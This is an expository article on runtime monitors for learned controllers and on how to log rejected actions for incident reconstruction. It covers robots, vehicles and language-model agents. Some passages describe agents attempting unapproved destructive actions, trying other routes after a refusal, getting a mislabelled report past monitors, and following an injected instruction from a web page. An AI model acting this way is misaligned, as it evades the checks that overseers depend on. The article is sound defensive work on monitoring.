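# Logging and incident reconstruction for learned controllers: recording the context around rejected actions

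## Learned controllers, monitors and rejected actions

A learned controller, also called a policy, is a control program trained on data to map each new observation to an action. Learned controllers steer robots, drones, aircraft and road vehicles, and language-model agents that operate software through tools also map observations to actions. Because nobody can check a policy for every situation it may meet, many developers place a simpler component, called a monitor, between the policy and the machine. The monitor tests the machine's state or the policy's proposed action, and it can block, alter or replace that action before it takes effect. An action that the monitor stops or changes is called a rejected action. Logging and incident reconstruction means keeping the data from around a rejection and using them to work out which monitor responded, whether the response was correct, and when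 the policy's behaviour began to go wrong.

The practice of adding a monitor grew out of control engineering and aviation. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that commercial aviation demands strict evidence of safety for any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. Neural networks are often too complex for a rigorous guarantee. With run-time assurance, engineers verify the monitor and its backup, which are small, and let the policy run unverified. The tutorial adds that they still need some confidence in the policy itself.

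### The control loop

The loop usually runs in fixed time steps. At each step, the sensors provide an observation, such as a camera image and the current speed. The policy turns the observation into a proposed action, such as a new speed and steering angle, and the monitor checks its condition. If the condition holds, the proposal goes to the motors unchanged. Otherwise, the motors receive either a corrected version of the proposal or the output of a fallback, a simpler behaviour such as braking to a stop. The action the motors receive is called the executed action, and its effects show up in the next observation.

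Hobbs and colleagues write u_des for the proposed ("desired") action and u_act for the executed ("actual") one. The mechanism between them is meant to keep the system within its safety constraints and, subject to that, to keep u_act as close as possible to u_des. When nothing is wrong, the two are identical. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) splits the mechanism into a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention scheme, which determines how the override happens. An investigator has good reason to treat these parts separately, because the fallback can make matters worse even when the monitor's alarm is correct.

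The monitor's condition must detect danger while the vehicle can still avoid a collision. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. For a vehicle with speed v and maximum deceleration a, the stopping distance is v²/(2a). If the clear distance ahead is d, the monitor should therefore track d − v²/(2a), and the vehicle can still stop while this quantity is above zero. In practice, a designer sets the limit at which the monitor rejects an action somewhat above zero, because sensing and braking take time. The margin is the distance between the monitored quantity and this limit.

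### Four kinds of monitor

The simplest arrangement is to switch to a backup controller. In the Simplex architecture, a complex, high-performance controller runs beside a simple one that engineers can verify. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) says that the system always rejects a command that might lead to instability and accepts every other command. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is sophisticated software specific to that aircraft. The secondary controller is derived from the control laws of the older 747, and the aircraft should always fly within the range of conditions that this controller can stabilise.

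ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021, first published in 2017) describes this arrangement for unmanned aircraft. ASTM calls the unverified part, which may be a neural network, the complex function. A safety monitor watches it, and a switch hands control to a recovery function when necessary. The standard sets two limits, one inside the other. Leaving the outer limit, the predefined bounds, counts as a failure of the whole system. Crossing the inner one, the trigger threshold, starts the recovery, so the gap between them has to leave enough time for detection, switching and the recovery manoeuvre. After the switch, a latched system stays with the recovery function until some release condition holds, while an unlatched one returns control to the complex function as soon as the state is safe again. The same problem may therefore appear in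 a log as one long rejection or as a burst of short ones, though ASTM tells designers to prevent frequent switching.

A shield or filter alters the action instead of handing over control. The usual mathematical tool is a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. At each step the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the available action u nearest to u_des that satisfies dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin h may shrink, but the permitted rate falls towards zero as the margin runs out. Wang and colleagues contrast the smooth corrections of such a filter with the erratic motion that a switch can produce when the policy keeps driving towards the boundary. Smooth corrections may leave no obvious moment of rejection in the log, because the filter may adjust a command by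 one per cent, then by five, then by forty. Other shields apply a yes-or-no test. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, describe a robot for which a learned policy and other sources propose 8 or 16 candidate actions at a time. The shield removes those that violate the robot's physical limits, and a fallback starts only if no candidate is left, so a rejection may not show in the robot's motion at all.

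Learned perception is least dependable on inputs unlike its training data, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs scores how unusual the current observation is and triggers a rejection above a threshold. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) attributes many subtle perception failures to changes in the environment, such as the weather. It also treats detection as hard, and designs the monitor and the controller together so that the system can tolerate the detector's mistakes. Another approach is to look for the effects of a bad input in the policy's outputs. He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, studied a neural network that guides a simulated aircraft down a runway from camera images, with dirt or an insect on the lens as the failure case. One of their checks limits the range of the network's outputs. Another raises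 an alarm only if a heading error of more than 10 degrees persists for about ten seconds, which prevents brief glitches from setting it off but delays the alarm until well after the fault.

Software agents have a counterpart in the permission check. A language-model agent acts by issuing tool calls, which are structured requests to run a command, edit a file or send a message. Before a call reaches the tool, the check compares the tool's name and arguments with a set of rules, and in some systems it refers doubtful cases to a second model or to a person. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, describes a filter that grants, modifies or withholds permission for robot commands, and that description also fits the permission check. Unlike a robot, a software agent has no brakes to apply after a refusal. The refusal commonly goes back to the agent as text, which becomes part of its next observation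 and may prompt it to try a different route.

Many systems run several monitors at once. For these systems, ASTM requires an arbitrator, a component that picks one response from recommendations that may conflict. The executed action reflects the arbitrator's choice and may not show which monitor prompted it.

### A delivery robot in low sun

Suppose that a delivery robot is travelling along a pavement at 1.5 metres per second. Its policy is a neural network that takes in camera images and range readings and puts out a forward speed and a turning rate 20 times a second, or one action every 50 milliseconds. Three monitors check it:

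- The input-novelty monitor scores how far the current camera image departs from the images in the training data.
- The stopping-distance monitor takes the clear distance ahead from a laser scanner and the speed from the wheels, and computes the margin. With a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.75 metres to stop.
- The command-limit monitor compares the proposed speed and turning rate with fixed maximum values.

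A rejection by any of them starts the same fallback, which brakes the robot to a stop.

The robot rounds a corner and low sun shines into its camera. Nine seconds later a monitor rejects an action and the robot halts. If the rejection is time zero, the glare begins at −9 seconds, which is 180 actions and roughly 13 metres earlier. A passer-by sees only a robot that has stopped for no obvious reason, and its final behaviour would be the same under at least three explanations. The glare may have degraded the policy until it steered towards a wall and the stopping-distance monitor rejected the action. The policy may have been driving well when the novelty score drifted over its threshold. Or the glare may have had nothing to do with it and a pedestrian stepped out.

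### Why a rejection deserves a record

Many rejections are near misses. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground, and nobody was hurt. Hobbs and colleagues open their tutorial with the event. The controller was human, but ASTM treats the pilot in such a system as the unassured function, the role a neural network would otherwise have. The seconds before the recovery hold much the same information as the seconds before a crash, and a fleet with few crashes may have many rejections to learn from. Not every rejection is a near miss, since a recovery can fail and some rejections prevent little harm. The monitor in *Mission-Level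 Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks whether a command leaves the vehicle able to complete its mission, so a rejection there may prevent nothing worse than an unfinished route.

A rejection also shows that the policy and monitor disagreed, which is worth knowing whichever of them was wrong. Test engineers have collected such disagreements without letting the monitor act on them. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) report in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* that during Have Raider, a flight test of a controller that flew one aircraft into formation with another, the automatic collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have intervened, while a human safety pilot provided the actual protection. When the monitor does intervene, a log of executed actions doesn't show what the policy proposed. Cao, Zhao and colleagues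 (2026) note in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* that different unsafe proposals can lead to the same executed action, which during training gives the learner little information about which proposals were worse. An investigator has the same difficulty, because the log would show "brake" whether the delivery robot's policy had proposed full speed ahead or a sharp turn into a wall.

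An investigator can also read a conventional controller's source code to find the branch that issued a command and the inputs that lead to it. A neural network has only its weights, often millions of numbers, and reading them does not show why it issued a command. The investigator can rerun a saved copy of the network, but needs the inputs from the incident to do so. The investigation therefore relies on recorded inputs and outputs in place of a readable rule.

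The monitor can be the component at fault. ASTM asks designers to choose a trigger threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate, and so accepts that some rejections will be unnecessary. Runway simulations by He and colleagues show how much the threshold matters. They varied the aircraft's starting position and heading and counted a run as successful if the aircraft stayed within a set distance of the centreline. Almost no runs succeeded with a limit of 30 feet, about half did at 40 feet, and all did with a large enough limit. Although the same network steered throughout, a monitor with the tightest limit would have raised an alarm on nearly every run, and one with the loosest limit would have raised none.

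A monitor can also make errors because its sensor data or its model of the world is wrong. The guarantee for Zhong and colleagues' shield holds only if the model of the robot and its surroundings is conservative, and it excludes unmodelled payloads and sensor blind spots. *Physical AI* warns that one fault in sensing, modelling or timing can invalidate both the permission and the fallback. If the delivery robot's stopping-distance monitor had relied on the camera instead of the laser scanner, the glare could have misled both the policy and the monitor. Investigators cannot check for such errors if the record contains only the monitor's verdict.

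### From train recorders to robots

In October 1853, after a railway collision in Ireland, a suggestion in *The Times* called for every train to carry a paper roll in a locked box, to log the turns of the wheels against time. The mathematician Charles Babbage made a similar proposal in 1864. Neither proposal seems to have led to a working device, and the first ones, Swiss instruments that recorded speed and time, date from 1891. Modern train recorders log the operation of protective systems as well as the driver's actions. In Britain, they record each operation of the automatic warning system and any override of a safety system, which is similar to logging a rejected action. Flight data recorders became standard on airliners in the second half of the twentieth century. Cars were later fitted with event data recorders, which keep a few seconds of data around a crash.

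*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. Current designs can record much more selectively. In Zhong and colleagues' design, when no candidate action is admissible, the robot tries four fallbacks in order: it stops, backs up to an earlier position, plans again, and finally calls for a human operator. The design specifies a log of the full observation window only for the call to the operator. For the other three fallbacks, it calls for reporting how often the robot reaches each one but doesn't require keeping the observations.

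## What each record contains

The basic unit of a log is the record of one control step. A good record lets an investigator follow a single decision from the sensor readings, through the policy and its monitors, to the machine's movement. Some logs hold far less. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a learned agent that investigates attacks on computer networks, and its log has four entries for each decision: the state of the network, the chosen action, the time and the policy version. An investigator could tell from these what the agent did and when, but not what a safeguard prevented. For example, the software withholds the option to give a final verdict until the agent has evidence from at least two sources, and the log doesn't show whether the agent would have chosen that option earlier.

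### The fields of one control step

A record needs a step number as well as a time stamp, because clocks drift and sometimes go wrong. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard recorder for robots that interact with people. Each of its operating records contains both the recorder's time and the robot's time, in case the two clocks disagree. The paper's sample log shows, apparently by accident, why a number helps. Record 13, a command to run, has the time 08:40:27.100 but sits between entries from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40. Individual sensor readings need times too, since a step may use a camera image from before the step began. The book *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends giving a policy the age and validity of each measurement along with its value. If the log also includes age and validity, an investigator can tell whether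 the path was clear or the laser scanner had stopped updating.

Software usually crops, rescales or filters sensor data before the policy receives them, so the record should contain both the raw and the processed observations. Some safety filters also change the observation. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) studies small drones that must keep apart while satellite navigation is unreliable. One of its filters replaces the observation with a worst-case estimate and relies on the policy's learned avoidance behaviour, which worked better than overriding the action. A log of actions alone would not reveal this filter, because it does not alter the policy's output and the proposed and executed actions would match at every step.

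For a language-model agent, the processed observation is the exact text the model receives before it acts. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) measures whether the rules that govern a task reach that text. An investigator needs the text to tell whether an agent broke a rule it had received or never received the rule.

The version field has to identify more than the neural network. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) examines policies that control robots based on images and instructions. The network's outputs are on a standard scale, and other software uses stored statistics to convert them into physical movements. If an engineer selects the wrong statistics, the same weights will move the robot differently. The paper therefore recommends recording a manifest, a list that includes a hash of the weights (a short fingerprint computed from the file), the conversion key, a hash of the statistics,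 the control frequency and how long the robot holds each action. A mismatch with the intended manifest is strong evidence that the robot was not running the intended controller, but a match rules out only this kind of error. The manifest should also include the monitor software and thresholds. Because the manifest rarely changes, each step's record needs only its identifier.

Many policies also have a memory. A recurrent network, for example, passes a set of numbers called its hidden state from one step to the next, so the same image can lead to different actions at different moments. Other policies choose partly at random, using a random seed. Without the hidden state and the seed, replaying a saved observation may not reproduce the original action. For a random policy, the probability of the chosen action is also useful. *FSPO* (2026) records it for a controller that picks conservative,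 balanced or exploratory settings while a language model trains. If a policy gave a dangerous action a probability of 0.97, the investigator needs to examine the policy itself. An action with a probability of 0.03 was a rare draw, and the investigator might ask why the developers allowed random choices in that situation.

Each record needs separate fields for the proposed and executed actions, and may need more than these two. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that software may clip a command, round it, convert it into one of a few discrete commands, or pass it through a safety layer before it reaches the motors. An ordinary speed limiter might alter a command that every monitor had approved. The safest practice is to record the command after each component that can change it.

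The record should also include the score and threshold of every monitor at every step, including those that did not reject the action. An investigator can't tell from the word "pass" whether a score was just inside the limit or far inside it, and engineers adjust thresholds between software releases. If a monitor has no entry, it may have approved the action, crashed or never run. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes AgenticRV, an architecture that connects several monitors to one language-model agent. It stores each monitor's verdict both in the monitor's own vocabulary and in a common one, such as permit, reject, inconclusive or error, and records whether the monitor responded properly. A developer can set the system to fail open, which lets an action through when a required verdict is missing, or to fail closed, which blocks it. In a fail-closed system, a rejection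 may therefore mean only that a monitor ran out of time.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) calls for recording the internal states of the robot's ethical governor, a monitor that checks actions against ethical rules. These states alone would not reveal a false sensor reading, so the paper goes too far in claiming that they would let an investigator discover exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision.

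After the verdict, the record lists both the executed action and the machine's measured response, because a brake command doesn't prove that the brakes worked. The last field is operator input, which covers emergency stops, overrides and spoken or typed instructions. In *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) planned a mock accident in which a neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed at home while her care robot wanders about, having not called for help. They concluded that investigators would probably need the robot's exchanges with her to establish what happened. Their list of likely data includes voice recordings, video, readings from sensors in the home and the robot's own estimate of the user's condition. With that estimate, investigators could tell whether the robot failed to notice the fall or noticed it but did not call anyone.

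### A complete record for the delivery robot

The table below gives an illustrative record for the delivery robot at time zero, the moment of the rejection.

| Field | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Step and time | Step 48,212; robot clock 16:42:07.350; recorder clock 16:42:07.362 | When did this happen, and in what order? |
| Manifest | Number 31: policy 3.2, monitors 1.4 | Which software and settings were running? |
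| Raw observations | Camera image, 38 ms old; laser scan, 12 ms old; wheel speed 1.50 m/s; all valid | What did the sensors deliver? |
| Processed observation | Cropped image and 64 range values | What did the policy receive? |
| Memory and seed | Hidden state of 128 numbers; seed 7719 | What else could have affected the choice? |
| Proposed action | 1.50 m/s forward, turning left at 35 degrees per second | What did the policy ask for? |
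| Input-novelty monitor | Score 0.81, threshold 0.90: pass | Was the image unusual? |
| Stopping-distance monitor | Clear distance 0.93 m; 0.18 m left after stopping; limit 0.20 m: reject | Could the robot still stop in time? |
| Command-limit monitor | 1.50 of 1.80 m/s; 35 of 60 degrees per second: pass | Was the command within its fixed limits? |
| Verdict | Reject, on the stopping-distance monitor; start fallback | Why did the system step in? |
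| Executed action | Brake at 1.5 m/s²; no turn | What did the motors receive? |
| Measured response | 1.47 m/s after 50 ms | What did the robot do? |
| Operator input | None | Did a person intervene? |

The robot needed 0.75 metres to stop and had 0.93 metres of clear path, which left a margin of 0.18 metres, 0.02 metres below the limit. The novelty monitor passed the image, so the investigator can rule out that its score had drifted over the threshold. The obstacle could still be a wall or a pedestrian. The laser scan should show which, since a wall appears as a long line of points and a pedestrian's legs as two small clusters.

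The response field contains the measured speed, 1.47 metres per second. Full braking for 50 milliseconds would have reduced the speed to about 1.43, which suggests that the brakes took roughly 30 milliseconds to act. The recorder could write this field only after the rest of the record, once the action had had time to take effect.

### Attempts and effects

An action and its result happen at different times, and a rejected action never produces its intended result. Ferrando's October 2026 paper therefore separates them into an audit trace of every request, including blocked ones, and a sequence of completed effects, which contains only the operations that took place.

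In one of the paper's examples, an agent that responds to computer incidents must get approval and save a checkpoint before it makes a destructive repair. Suppose it saves the checkpoint but requests the repair without approval. A monitor blocks the request, and the agent then gets approval and tries again. The audit trace contains two repair requests, but the sequence of effects contains one repair. An investigator needs the audit trace to find out whether the agent tried to skip approval, and the sequence of effects to find out what changed on the computer. With a single undifferentiated list, the investigator might conclude that the repair ran twice. Deleting the blocked request would prevent that mistake, but it would also remove the evidence of the attempt.

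The distinction also affects what later rejections mean. A monitor might enforce the rule that the agent must never make an unapproved request. One such request breaks the rule permanently, even if the system blocks it. If the system blocks every action while the monitor reports a violation, it will also reject later valid requests, and the log will contain a long run of rejections although only the first request was unsafe. Ferrando recommends a gate that checks the current request against the relevant history. If *u* is the sequence of completed effects, *x* is the requested effect and *L* is the set of safe sequences, the gate allows *x* only if *u* followed by *x* is in *L*. A blocked request leaves *u* unchanged, so the agent can recover. Resetting the monitor after each rejection is a poor substitute because it may erase approvals or cancellations that still matter.

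Ferrando proves that every completed sequence stays within *L* if every effect passes through the gate, the system handles checks and effects one at a time, the gate rejects every unsafe candidate, and a rejection actually stops the operation. If an unsafe effect appears in the log, the investigator can check which of these conditions failed. For example, a tool call may have bypassed the gate. The proof covers only allowing and blocking, so when a system substitutes another action, someone has to check the substitute as well. This matters for robots, where a rejection usually starts a fallback that has effects of its own.

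The paper reports a test of the arrangement on seven scripted workflows with 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe. One monitor tracked approvals and checkpoints, and the other inspected outgoing reports. Each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through. Together they stopped all six and blocked none of the safe ones. Ferrando confirmed this with a separate ledger of effects, so the count did not depend on the monitors' verdicts. Because the script fixed the requests in advance, the result cannot be used to estimate error rates in ordinary use.

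*Ghost in the Context* similarly counts unsafe proposals separately from executed violations. It also counts safe completions, unnecessary refusals, malformed outputs and runs with no action. An agent that executes few violations may still propose many, in which case its safety depends heavily on the monitor. *FSPO* also stores actions and outcomes as separate records. The two sequences need a shared identifier for each operation, and a blocked attempt needs an explicit verdict. Otherwise, an attempt with no matching outcome could be a rejection, a software crash or a lost record.

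For the delivery robot, the proposed left turn belongs only among the attempts. The effects contain the braking and the measured fall in speed.

### Four published designs

Much of this work on robots began with the ethical black box of Winfield and colleagues. Their draft standard has one record that describes the robot, one that describes the contents of the log, and a fixed number of operating records. When storage is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest operating records. These records have fields for motors, touch and infrared sensors, sound clips, camera frames, typed or spoken commands, and a decision code with a reason. The sample record gives "obstacle detected" as the reason a small wheeled robot turns left, and the infrared readings show which sensors had detected the obstacle.

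However, nearly all of these fields are optional. An operating record must contain only a size, date, time, checksum and the time on the robot's clock, so a recorder could comply with the draft while storing nothing about what the robot sensed or did. The draft has separate fields for the commanded and actual position of each motor, but the sample record contains only the actual positions. The draft also has no dedicated field for a monitor's score or threshold. A manufacturer could put these in a free-form field, but investigators would then need that manufacturer's documentation to read them.

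The suggested sampling rates are also low for a fast controller. Motors and short-range sensors are sampled once every two seconds, and the camera once every ten seconds if the robot moves slowly. The delivery robot takes 40 actions in two seconds and travels 15 metres in ten. Its nine seconds of glare could fall entirely between two images. The rates were intended for slower indoor robots and were published as defaults in a first draft for comment.

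*ParallelCBF* (Ma, Yang and Lu, 2026) presents software for training drone controllers with a filter that corrects their actions using a control barrier function. At each step, the filter returns the corrected action, a diagnostic flag and the value of every barrier. The barrier values provide the margin that the ethical black box lacks. A separate component keeps recent measurements in a rolling buffer and writes them to a file when a training run halts.

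A logged barrier value helped the developers find a bug. An evaluation had reported a collision in every run, but at the end of a run the main barrier (the squared distance to the obstacle minus the obstacle's squared radius) was 20,042.7, which put the drone about 141 metres from the nearest obstacle. The developers found no invalid numbers in the actions and traced the fault to the simulator, which used the same flag for hitting an obstacle and for leaving the test area. After they separated the two, all 200 runs ended with the drone outside the area and none with a collision, so the policy was still useless. If they had logged only the collision flag, they might have spent their time on the safety filter.

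ParallelCBF has clear gaps as a recorder for deployed machines. It saves the buffer when training halts, but not when the filter makes an ordinary correction. The paper's examples of saved data are mostly training measurements, such as loss history, and do not include camera images or the policy's hidden state. The first release runs only in a two-dimensional toy simulation.

*AEROS* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot architecture that logs every blocked action. The robot gains skills from installable modules, and a separate runtime checks each action against permissions and safety rules. Each log entry identifies the module and includes the "execution context", which the paper does not define. Naming the module is useful when several modules can command the same arm. In tests with 1,800 permission requests, the runtime blocked every invalid request and no valid ones. Qin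 and colleagues note that fixed rules guarantee this result, and that the test only confirmed that they had programmed the rules correctly.

AEROS logs blocked actions but not accepted ones, so an investigator can't see whether the policy was getting worse before the first block. AEROS's rules are also yes-or-no tests, so they don't measure how close an action came to breaking them. The runtime can weaken an action as well as reject it, but the paper's formal model allows only the original action or a block. A log that followed the model would have no field for the weakened version.

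StepSafe is a language model that monitors other agents. As Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, describe it, the monitor reads the task, the access rules, part of the history and the proposed action, and then chooses to continue, ask a question or stop. Its verdict has ten fields:

- the decision and a risk score;
- the data or resource at issue;
- the rule broken, the agent's error, the resulting harm and the source of the unsafe pressure;
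- the timing of the action relative to the violation;
- a clarifying question, if there is one;
- the evidence, which cites the earliest record that supports the verdict.

The evidence field is the most useful for reconstruction. If an agent tries to send a private file to a stranger, the verdict might cite a web page from 20 steps earlier that contained a malicious instruction. None of the other three designs points the investigator to an earlier event.

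The citation comes from a language model and may be wrong. In tests, the larger version of StepSafe failed to intervene in time on 21.7 per cent of unsafe runs and raised an alarm on about a quarter of safe ones. Gu and colleagues used automatic checks on the training data to confirm that each quotation matched the history, that the cited record existed and came earlier, and that nothing referred to future events. An investigator could run the same checks on verdicts from a deployed system. They would catch an invented citation, but not a real one that is irrelevant. A log would also have to supply the clock time, software version and result of the action, which the verdict doesn't include. It should also contain the part of the history that the monitor received, because the monitor can't cite a record it didn't receive.

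| Field | Ethical black box | ParallelCBF | AEROS | StepSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Two clocks, required | Time of halt | Not specified | Timing relative to violation only |
| Observations | Optional | Not listed among saved data | "Execution context", undefined | Earliest supporting record |
| Version | Robot version, optional | Hashes of dataset and training plan | Module version, in its manifest | None |
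| Memory and seed | None | Not listed among saved data | None | None |
| Proposed action | Decision code, optional | Yes | If blocked | Input to monitor, not part of verdict |
| Monitor scores | None | Every barrier value | None | Risk score |
| Verdict | Reason, optional | Diagnostic flag | Blocks only | Ten fields |
| Executed action | Optional | Yes | None | None |
| Measured response | Optional | Simulated position and speed | None | None |
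| Operator input | Optional | None | Not specified | Question, but not the reply |

No design in the table has a field for the policy's memory or random seed. The ethical black box best records what the robot physically did, and ParallelCBF best records margins. A developer could combine the two and add an AEROS-style module name and, for software agents, a citation like StepSafe's.

### Raw data, features and hashes

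Images take up much more space than most fields in the delivery robot's record. In the ethical black box's sample log, one camera frame is 307,200 bytes. At 20 frames of that size a second, the robot would produce about 6 megabytes a second, or 22 gigabytes an hour. Developers can keep the raw images, reduce them to features, or store only a hash.

Raw data allow the widest range of later analyses. An investigator can run a new detector on an old image or look for something nobody thought to measure at the time. A camera frame saved as a JPEG is not fully raw, because compression discards fine detail. If the policy received the uncompressed image, a replay from the JPEG could produce a slightly different action.

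Features are measurements derived from the raw data, such as the clear distance ahead or the novelty score. They may need only a few bytes, but the developer has to decide in advance which ones will matter. If the delivery robot had kept the clear distance of 0.93 metres and discarded the laser scan, an investigator could not use that number to distinguish the wall from the pedestrian. Similarly, an investigator could rerun the later layers of a neural network from its internal features alone, but couldn't check whether the earlier layers had processed the image correctly.

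Ferrando states the underlying condition for monitors, and it applies equally to archives. The reduced data are sufficient to answer a question if any two possible histories that look the same after the reduction have the same answer. Formally, obs(τ) = obs(τ′) must imply b(τ) = b(τ′), where obs(τ) is what remains of a history τ after the reduction and b(τ) is the correct answer for that history. In one test, an agent obtained approval for incident A and then tried to send a report on incident B. With the incident labels removed, this looked identical to a proper report on A, and the monitors let it through. Dropping whole events can also mislead. If a rule requires approval within the last six events, deleting routine diagnostic events makes an old approval appear more recent.

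A hash preserves the least information. *FSPO* uses SHA-256 hashes for the state before and after each action, and each is 32 bytes long regardless of the original's size. An investigator can use a hash to confirm that a surviving copy is unchanged, but can't rebuild the original from it. *FSPO* requires that an auditor be able to recompute the hash from visible telemetry, which is possible only if somebody has kept the telemetry. If the delivery robot stored only a hash of the glare image, the image would be lost. An investigator couldn't even tell from the hash whether the image resembled the previous one, because changing one pixel produces an entirely different hash. However, anyone can recover a short value with few possibilities, such as a tool name, by hashing every candidate and seeing which one matches, so hashing doesn't reliably conceal such values.

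Hashing saves storage but not necessarily computing time. In Ferrando's measurements on a laptop, passing a 256-kilobyte payload to a monitor in full added 246 microseconds compared with skipping the event, and hashing it added 751, because the computer had to read the whole payload. The hashing time is about 1.5 per cent of the delivery robot's 50-millisecond step, which is acceptable for one image but less so for several cameras.

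The delivery robot can therefore store its actions, the monitor's scores and the thresholds at every step. A practical choice for the images and laser scans is to hold them briefly in memory and save them only when an event triggers a recording.

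## What starts a recording

The delivery robot's images and laser scans first go into a ring buffer, a fixed-size memory in which the newest data overwrite the oldest. A trigger is the condition that makes the recorder copy part of that buffer into permanent storage. In the European Union's rules for crash recorders, "capture" means the temporary buffering. If no trigger fires, new data eventually overwrite what is in the buffer, so the choice of triggers determines which failures anyone can study later.

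### Physical thresholds

The event data recorder (EDR) in a road vehicle reacts to a physical measurement, usually a sudden change of speed. This trigger needs no information from the policy or its monitors, so it works even when they have all failed. But it can miss light impacts. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), advice commissioned by Britain's Department for Transport, notes that these recorders typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags. So they may save nothing when a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist.

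Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian and the two move on together. By conservation of momentum, the car's new speed is 10 × 1,500/1,575, or 9.52 metres per second. Firm braking would also slow the car by about half a metre per second in a tenth of a second. A speed-change threshold low enough to record this collision would therefore also record a great deal of ordinary braking.

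Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, may distinguish impacts from braking better, because an impact usually builds up faster. The European Commission wants to develop jerk-based triggers and adjust the speed-change thresholds, according to *Input for EDR Step 3 topics*, a summary by the regulation-tracking service GlobalAutoRegs. Potholes and kerbs also produce jerk, so some needless recordings would remain. As a long-term option, the Commission proposes to explore collision detection by the automated driving system itself. That might catch more pedestrian collisions, but the trigger would depend on the software under investigation.

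Heavy vehicles make the problem worse because a 40-tonne lorry barely slows when it hits a car. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), OICA and CLEPA, the trade associations for vehicle manufacturers and parts suppliers, consider three triggers unreliable signs of a crash in these vehicles: the vehicle's last stop, the activation of a safety system, and sudden deceleration. They also consider the deceleration trigger too sensitive for a recorder that must store detailed data for several months. They would rely on a detected collision together with either the airbag system, where the vehicle has one, or a new independent trigger. The airbag option would do little to capture collisions with pedestrians, so the value of their proposal depends on how well the vehicle detects collisions.

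Physical thresholds also miss most rejected actions, because a successful fallback prevents the shock. The delivery robot brakes gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared, so a recorder with only a shock sensor would save nothing from its halt in the low sun.

### Rejections and shrinking margins

The obvious way to record a rejected action is to use the rejection as the trigger. This preserves near misses that a shock sensor would not detect, but it also saves a window of data for every false alarm and saves nothing when the monitor misses a danger.

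In some designs, engineers first have to decide what counts as a rejection. The shield of Zhong and colleagues may remove a few candidate actions at many steps of a normal journey. If each removal triggered a recording, the recorder would rarely stop. It is better to start recording when no candidate is left, or when the shield has removed an unusually large share. A filter that corrects actions smoothly needs a threshold on the size of the correction, which is the difference between u_act and u_des. A threshold of 20 per cent would miss a policy that needs a 15 per cent correction for ten seconds, so the recorder should also add up the corrections over the last few seconds.

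A margin trigger can start a recording before any action is rejected. The delivery robot's stopping-distance limit is 0.20 metres, so the trigger could be set at 0.35 metres to record whenever the robot comes within 0.15 metres of that limit. It would also record long stretches in which the robot safely follows a pedestrian along a narrow pavement.

The rate of change helps to separate these cases. The time left before a margin runs out is the margin divided by the speed at which it is shrinking. A margin of 0.6 metres that shrinks by 1.5 metres per second will last 0.4 seconds, while a steady margin of 0.1 metres will last indefinitely. A trigger based only on the time left would ignore the steady margin, although the robot would have little room if the pedestrian stopped. Designers can use both the time left and the size of the margin as conditions, with a stricter limit for steady margins.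 Neither condition covers a quantity that no monitor measures. For example, the glare might make the policy steer the wrong way along an empty pavement, where the stopping-distance margin would stay large.

### Anomaly scores

An anomaly score measures how far the policy's inputs, outputs or internal activity depart from normal, so it can flag a fault that nobody wrote a specific rule for. The threshold for recording can be lower than the threshold for rejection, because a false alarm uses some storage but doesn't stop the robot. At time zero, the delivery robot's novelty score was 0.81 and the rejection threshold was 0.90. A recording threshold of 0.75 would have recorded the glare even if the stopping-distance monitor had never triggered.

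Even a low error rate produces many recordings, because the robot computes 20 scores a second, or 72,000 an hour. If one in a thousand exceeds the threshold by chance, the recorder starts 72 times an hour and, at 20 seconds per recording, saves up to 24 minutes of every hour. Requiring several high scores in a row would prevent many of these false starts but miss very brief faults.

Some needless recordings would show new situations that the policy handles well, such as street decorations or a first snowfall. The novelty score also misses bad decisions on familiar inputs. If the training data contained many examples of robots passing too close to parked bicycles, another close pass would look normal.

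### Human takeovers

A recording can start when a person takes over, such as when a driver seizes the wheel or a remote operator stops the machine. People may react to things that no monitor checks, such as a child who looks about to run. This trigger misses whatever the person fails to notice, and it is useless when nobody is supervising. It also saves routine events, such as a driver taking control at the end of a motorway or touching the wheel by accident. An operator who selects a reason afterwards can help investigators sort these cases, though the reason may be a guess.

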